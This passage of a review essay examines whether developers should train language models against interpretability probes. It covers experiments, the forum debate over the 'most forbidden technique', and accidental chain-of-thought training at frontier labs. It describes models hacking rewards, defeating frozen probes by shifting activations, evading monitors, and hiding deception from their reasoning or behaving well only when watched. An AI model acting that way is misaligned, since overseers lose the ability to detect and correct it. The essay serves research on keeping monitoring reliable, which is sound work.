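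Neither repair was part of a training loop. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen and updated probes during training itself. The researchers started with two models that comply with harmful requests: a Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction removed and an early Mistral 7B. At each step, the model wrote responses to harmful and harmless prompts, and a probe scored every token. The loss was

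L = average of max(0, 1 + z) + β · KL

where z is the probe's score, positive for harmful text, and the KL term limits changes on ordinary instructions. The gradient passed through the probe.

When the probe was frozen, its loss fell to zero, but a judge's average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. The activations of harmful and harmless responses had moved together along the probe's direction until both were on the harmless side. The same uniform shift also weakened Wehner and Fritz's toxicity penalty.

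Updating the probe after every step prevents the model from meeting the objective by lowering all the scores together. The refitted probe's boundary moves down with the scores, so harmful text scores as high as before.

The updated probes reduced harmfulness substantially, with little loss of general ability, and rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training. It isn't clear how much the rotation contributed, because a new threshold alone would have corrected for a uniform shift.

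The models didn't learn to refuse, however. At the selected checkpoints, at most 1% of their responses to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" can be a delicious dish and gave a recipe for fajitas. Many other responses were broken text, especially from Mistral. The probe's score specified only what the models should avoid.

Honesty training gave cleaner results. Qwen3-14B's honesty score on the MASK benchmark rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several. Its responses stayed coherent. The researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same 100 prompts they used to calculate these scores, so the scores are somewhat inflated.

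### Whether retraining makes a concept unreadable

Nanda objects to repeatedly retraining the probe because this could leave no probe that works after training. Training against a frozen probe pushes the model to defeat only one particular vector, so a new probe will probably still work afterwards. If the trainer keeps fitting new probes, training can satisfy the objective only by changing the model's behaviour or by defeating every probe the trainer could fit.

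A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* described three possible outcomes. The model may improve without moving the concept, it may move the concept to where a new probe can still detect it, or it may make the concept unreadable. The probe needs refitting only in the second case. Nanda is generally willing to risk training on a probe once, and the commenter argued that the model will probably move the concept in a similar way next time, so training on the refitted probe carries about the same risk.

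Nanda answered that repeated refitting will eventually make probing impossible, because it puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable".

Even if the commenter is right about each round, the risk adds up over many rounds. If the rounds were independent, a 2% chance per round of making the concept unreadable would become a 64% chance after 50 rounds. But the rounds are not independent, and the pressure stops once the model's responses are harmless and so satisfy the probe. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether changing the behaviour is easier than hiding it.

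The harmfulness experiment tests this directly, with about 50 rounds of refitting. Afterwards, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the finished models. The table shows the AUC at the best layer.

| Probes used in training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One linear probe, frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe, continuously updated | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe, refitted from scratch | 0.88 | 0.90 |
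| Sixteen non-linear probes, frozen | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Sixteen non-linear probes, continuously updated | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Sixteen non-linear probes, refitted from scratch | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Refitting changed the results by at most 0.01 compared with freezing. For honesty, new probes reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. Wehner and Fritz used frozen probes in their toxicity penalty, but the probes they retrained afterward also worked about as well as before.

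One reason may be that the model had an easier way to reduce the loss than representing harmful text as harmless. The researchers refitted the probes on a fixed set of harmful and harmless responses but applied the loss to what the model wrote, so the model could write about a harmless topic such as fajitas instead. If the loss were applied to fixed harmful text, the model could reduce it only by representing that text as harmless, so Nanda's objection should apply more strongly there.

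When the researchers refitted the probe from scratch after each step, harmfulness became harder to read at some later layers, which is a small sign of the effect Nanda predicts. This change is not visible in a table of the best layers. The runs were also short, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, whereas Nanda's claim is about what happens eventually. A stronger test would train for thousands of steps on a behaviour that the model cannot give up without losing reward.

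## Keeping an independent check, and the dispute over training on internals

Nanda's worry about refitting is part of a wider dispute over whether developers should train on a model's internals at all. Developers can also use internals to test a finished model, for example to find out whether it is lying or behaves well only because it has noticed that someone is watching. If they train a model until a lie detector stops firing, they can't tell whether the model has stopped lying or the detector has stopped working.

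In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned this objection into a rule. He said that developers should train a model only on its outputs, never on the method that produced them or on what an interpretability technique shows about that method, because they need the technique to find out when the model is misbehaving. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, had argued in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," because training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

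Models trained against a monitor have sometimes learned to evade it. But a model can become harder to monitor even without learning new ways to evade detection. Suppose a policy hacks its reward in half of 1,000 rollouts, and a probe catches 90% of the hacks with no false alarms. Training then eliminates everything the probe flags and leaves the other rollouts in their original proportions.

| | Honest | Hacks the probe catches | Hacks the probe misses |
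|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| After training | 909 | 0 | 91 |

Hacking falls from 50% to 9%, but the probe now catches none of it. Both halves of Yudkowsky's statement are true here.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a 2026 forum post by williawa, argues similarly but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Because an accurate probe misses few hacks, williawa argues, most of the rollouts that training reinforces are honest. Training methods can therefore differ widely in how much misbehaviour they remove for a given loss of interpretability. Of three methods, williawa ranks a gradient through the probe as worst, a reward without a gradient as better, and a reward from a frozen reader as best.

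This argument is weaker when hacks receive more reward than honest work. In the example, missed hacks and honest rollouts received the same reward. If missed hacks receive even slightly more, their share grows with every update.

Mowshowitz's rule also covers indirect uses of a monitor, such as developers fixing a coding task after the monitor detects a model exploiting it. OpenAI researchers whom Mowshowitz quotes note that fixing only the loopholes a monitor finds could favour the ones it cannot find, although they had seen no evidence of this.

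### Whether internals differ from behaviour

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda mainly replies that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want. Developers already train on ratings of a model's answers, so he considers singling out internals an "isolated demand for rigor" unless evidence shows that they are worse. He adds that internals might capture things behaviour does not show, such as whether a model did something for the right reasons.

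Bronson Schoen, an AI safety researcher, answered that the important difference is what developers can still check afterwards. After training on behaviour, they can check the model's written reasoning and then its internals, but if they train on internals and the bad behaviour disappears, they have nothing further upstream to check. The charge of inconsistency also does not apply to every critic. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects even to training on human ratings of outputs, because this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

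Nanda responded that "internals" covers many different tools. If linear probes for one concept stop working, non-linear probes may still work, and so may probes for other concepts. Nanda also doubts that there is much to lose yet, because no existing lie detector seems good enough to rely on.

In a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepts part of each side's argument. Kokotajlo sees no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but not on reasoning, but thinks developers must keep at least one test and never train on it or anything remotely similar. The post's author is less sure that this is essential, and points out that parents rarely avoid teaching children how to behave in some situation just to keep it as a test, though the author admits that the analogy is imperfect.

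An example by Matt MacDermott, which the same post recounts, shows why testing with a detector is different from training on it. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model. An alignment test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a model can easily learn to get around it. If the developer trains against the test, every model passes and still only 10% are aligned. If the developer instead trains without the test and discards every model that fails it, the share of accepted models that are aligned is

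(0.1 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

The example assumes that training against the test never makes a model more aligned. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, since penalties based on probes have stopped some models from hacking their tests. Nanda wants to study empirically how far the assumption is wrong for a particular method.

### Who has to prove what

Schoen also argues that AI companies, in practice, assume a useful training method does no damage until someone shows that it does. A method that seems to stop reward hacking would probably go into use even if nobody had a held-out detector they trusted. Schoen thinks the burden of proof should be on the companies to show that such a method is safe.

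Nanda expects any damage to be easy to demonstrate, but thinks critics would also have to show either that the method had failed at its purpose or that the interpretability tool it broke was important. This standard is hard to meet while the tools are immature, because a method could ruin a tool before anyone knew how useful it would become.

Nanda and Schoen are partly answering different questions. Nanda defends research on the methods, while Schoen mainly objects to using them in products without evidence. Someone can support the experiments and still require a developer to pass a held-out test before release. The questions are linked, though, because research makes a method easier to use. Nanda thinks this is why some people oppose the research itself.

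People also disagree about how quickly companies would adopt such methods. In early 2026, Nanda thought that adding internals to a frontier company's training system would be so much trouble that the company would do it only for a large gain. A commenter estimated that the necessary changes would take a few days. Critics also suspected that Goodfire planned to sell such methods to frontier companies. Nanda doubted it, because there were only about five possible customers, and each could probably rediscover the work for less than $25 million. Nanda thought companies that fine-tune open models were a more likely market.

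Goodfire has since put its tools on general sale, and by August 2026 a subscription cost $1,000 a month. Its *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises the Silico platform as the first for "intentional model design". Goodfire accompanied the platform's private beta with a demonstration of training on probe rewards, according to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a literature review by a researcher at the group Aether.

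That month, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Thinking in Silico* that the company had made such rewards work on models with up to a trillion parameters. Balsam also said that models sometimes evade the probe, and that with current knowledge it would be bad to use these methods on "alignment critical properties", giving deception under strong training pressure as an example. Balsam still opposes a blanket ban, because the subject is badly understudied and developers will have to shape training somehow.

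Schoen's worry about commercial use therefore looks reasonable, because the tools are on sale before anyone knows when they are safe to use for the most important properties. The risk also depends on which behavior the customer trains. Nanda would worry much less about using internals to stop a model from adding needless error handling to its code than about using them to make it honest.

### Changing what the reward can reach

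Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, thinks the critics are right about language models but that another design might avoid the problem. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) starts from human compassion. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering. The brain's reward system must therefore respond to something inside the brain's learned model of the world, so the brain is in effect training on its own internals.

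Byrnes argues that this works because the brain learns beliefs and desires separately. Prediction errors update the beliefs, and rewards update the desires, which Byrnes models as a linear function of the beliefs. A reward that depends on beliefs therefore changes what a person wants without directly changing the beliefs. Language models lack this separation because the same weights produce both beliefs and desires.

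A frozen reader provides part of this separation, because the reward cannot alter the activations that the probe reads. But the policy's own knowledge and goals still share weights. One commenter suggested restricting which weights a reward may change, but acknowledged that a language model may have no distinct set of weights for its desires. Byrnes later added that, even in a brain-like design, the reward can still reinforce a harmful plan if the system happens to form one that the probe misses.

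Byrnes allows one exception for ordinary language models, when interpretability is complete enough to detect any harmful thought. When it is less complete, the danger depends on how well the tool captures what the model relies on. A model can easily stop using one direction, but a tool that tracked the structure the model needs for its task would be harder to evade. It is difficult to know in advance which kind of tool one has. The arithmetic probe's failure as a reward shows that accuracy on ordinary text is not enough to tell.

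### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire's approach is to shape what the model learns from each example instead of penalising the result. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, uses a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on such texts teaches both habits. To see this in advance, Goodfire computes for each sparse-autoencoder feature

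cᵢ = average over tokens of sᵢ (fᵢ · ∂L/∂h)

where fᵢ is the feature's vector, sᵢ is its strength at that token, and ∂L/∂h is the gradient of the training loss. The features that the text would change include arithmetic and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". A trainer could then keep the arithmetic and drop the rest.

McGrath warns that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient does not work. Fitting the data still requires pirate speech, so the model learns to produce it another way. McGrath names preventative steering and CAFT among the methods that inspired this principle of "not fighting backprop".

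Critics can answer that a trainer can select only among the features the tool shows. The formula gives zero for any feature that is inactive on the text, even if training would later activate it, and it omits whatever the autoencoder fails to represent. Training may then put the unwanted lesson into the parts the tool misses.

McGrath's main evidence that a probe can still work after training is the hallucination experiment, in which the probe could still detect false claims. This is encouraging, but the reward scored only the repairs, so the policy had little to gain from evading that probe. The probes that graded the repairs also kept working, which is better evidence. In McGrath's view, all the proposed ways to keep interpretability valid as a test are hypothetical, and developers should test them extensively before using them in a frontier training run.

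### What makes a check independent

Most people in this dispute agree that developers should keep some checks out of training. A second check helps only to the extent that it fails on different cases. Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of bad cases. If their errors are independent, both miss the same case 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they always fail together, they miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. In between, the share that both miss is

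0.01 + 0.09ρ

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Even a modest correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the independent rate.

Two probes trained on the same examples can easily share a blind spot, because each learns whatever separates the two groups in those examples. In the earlier example, formal style accompanied deception, and training lowered the probe's score mainly by changing the style. Suppose a trainer checks the result with a second probe, fitted to the same examples at another layer, and a third, fitted to examples matched for style. If both features are present at every layer, the scores might be:

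| Probe | Direction | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 0.8 deception + 0.6 style | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Held out, same examples | 0.6 deception + 0.8 style | 2.8 | 0.57 |
| Held out, matched examples | Deception only | 2.0 | 1.63 |

The second probe's score improves even more than the first's, although the reply is still mostly deceptive. Only the probe trained on different data detects the deception. The success of held-out probes in earlier experiments, such as the one on toxicity, is therefore more convincing when those probes were trained on different data.

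*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* distinguishes two ways checks can be correlated: they may miss the same cases, or they may get worse together when training optimises one of them. The first does not reliably predict the second. For example, the two probes in the table that respond to style might look independent on ordinary text because noise at their different layers makes their errors unrelated, but training would still defeat both by changing the style. To find out whether checks get worse together, developers have to train a model against one and measure the others.

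Using a different layer for the check gives only limited independence, because whatever an early layer writes to the residual stream tends to persist in later layers. Using different examples helps more, if they don't have the same confounders as the original ones.

Checking with a different method can also help. McGrath suggests using faster tools, such as sparse autoencoders, during training and reserving slower, more thorough ones for the final test. One candidate for that test is an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. But McGrath notes that if all interpretability tools rely on a shared assumption about how models represent information, that limits how different they can be.

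*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool in which one language model turns an activation into a written description and another turns the description back into an activation. Unlike a probe, the tool needs no labeled examples of deception, so it cannot inherit a confounder from such labels. But it reads the same activations as a probe, and training may have changed those.

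A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, is another possible check, and people can read it directly. Kokotajlo considers it the best candidate for a check that developers never train on. But Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted by Mowshowitz, warns that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of the chain of thought. The Aether researcher also argues that training on probes is safer than training on the chain of thought, because developers can hold back probes built from other data and layers, whereas all monitors of the reasoning use the same text.

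Behavioural tests are the furthest from activations, but they are not necessarily independent of a probe, because the same grader may be used for both, as Gemini was in the hallucination experiment. They are also weakest where internals would be most valuable for training. For example, developers cannot determine from good behaviour under observation whether a model behaves well only because it is being observed. For such properties, the main alternative to one internal tool may be another internal tool.

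### What it costs to keep a check in reserve

MacDermott's example can show how much a second test helps. Suppose the developer has two tests, A and B, each as accurate as before, and keeps training new models until a model passes.

| How the developer uses the tests | Accepted models that are aligned | Models trained for each one accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Test with A and B, independent errors | 90% | 11.1 |
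| Test with A and B, identical errors | 50% | 5.6 |
| Train against A, test with B | 50% | 5.6 |
| Train against A, which also defeats B | 10% | 1 |

The best result requires about 11 complete training runs, which few developers could afford for a frontier model. Now suppose that training against A raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%. If B still works, 90% of the accepted models are again aligned, but the developer needs only two runs for each accepted model. If the training also defeats B, checking with B adds nothing, and only 50% of the accepted models are aligned. Training on internals is therefore worthwhile in this example only if it brings a large real improvement and leaves B intact.

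A reserved test can also lose its value as a check without any training on its score. If developers change their methods after every failure, they gradually select methods that pass that particular test. A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, crediting the idea to Herbie Bradley, concluded that developers should train on a test once it has lost most of that value. Waiting until then would at least delay the loss, but developers would need to know when the test has stopped being informative.

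*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes running the safety evaluations on a version of the model from before any training on internals. The developer would trust the later version no more than the earlier one, and would have to publish both. This protects the evaluations but cannot detect problems that the later training introduces.

### What frontier developers have disclosed

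As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have disclosed training a released model on concept directions or probe scores, not counting ordinary reward models. Companies publish few details of their training, so this is weak evidence about what they do in private.

The uses they have disclosed are monitoring and testing. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning. An earlier Anthropic card describes experiments with activation oracles and sparse-autoencoder features as tools for investigating a model's alignment. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) covers probes that screen conversations for misuse, which add almost no compute because the model has already computed the activations. None of this is training on internals. But if Anthropic changed its training tasks because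 of the monitoring results, that would be indirect pressure under Mowshowitz's rule.

Developers have had trouble keeping even the chain of thought, a simpler check, out of training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that, all else being equal, companies avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the training signal, one of which went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic also exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid such training.

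OpenAI made a similar mistake. A grader that could see the chain of thought scored 1.5% of the training rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The review describes how such an error could remove a model's rare passages about misaligned goals but leave the rest of its reasoning as easy to monitor as before, so that an average score would not reveal the damage. To check whether a reserved test still works, developers therefore need examples of the rare behaviour it is meant to catch.
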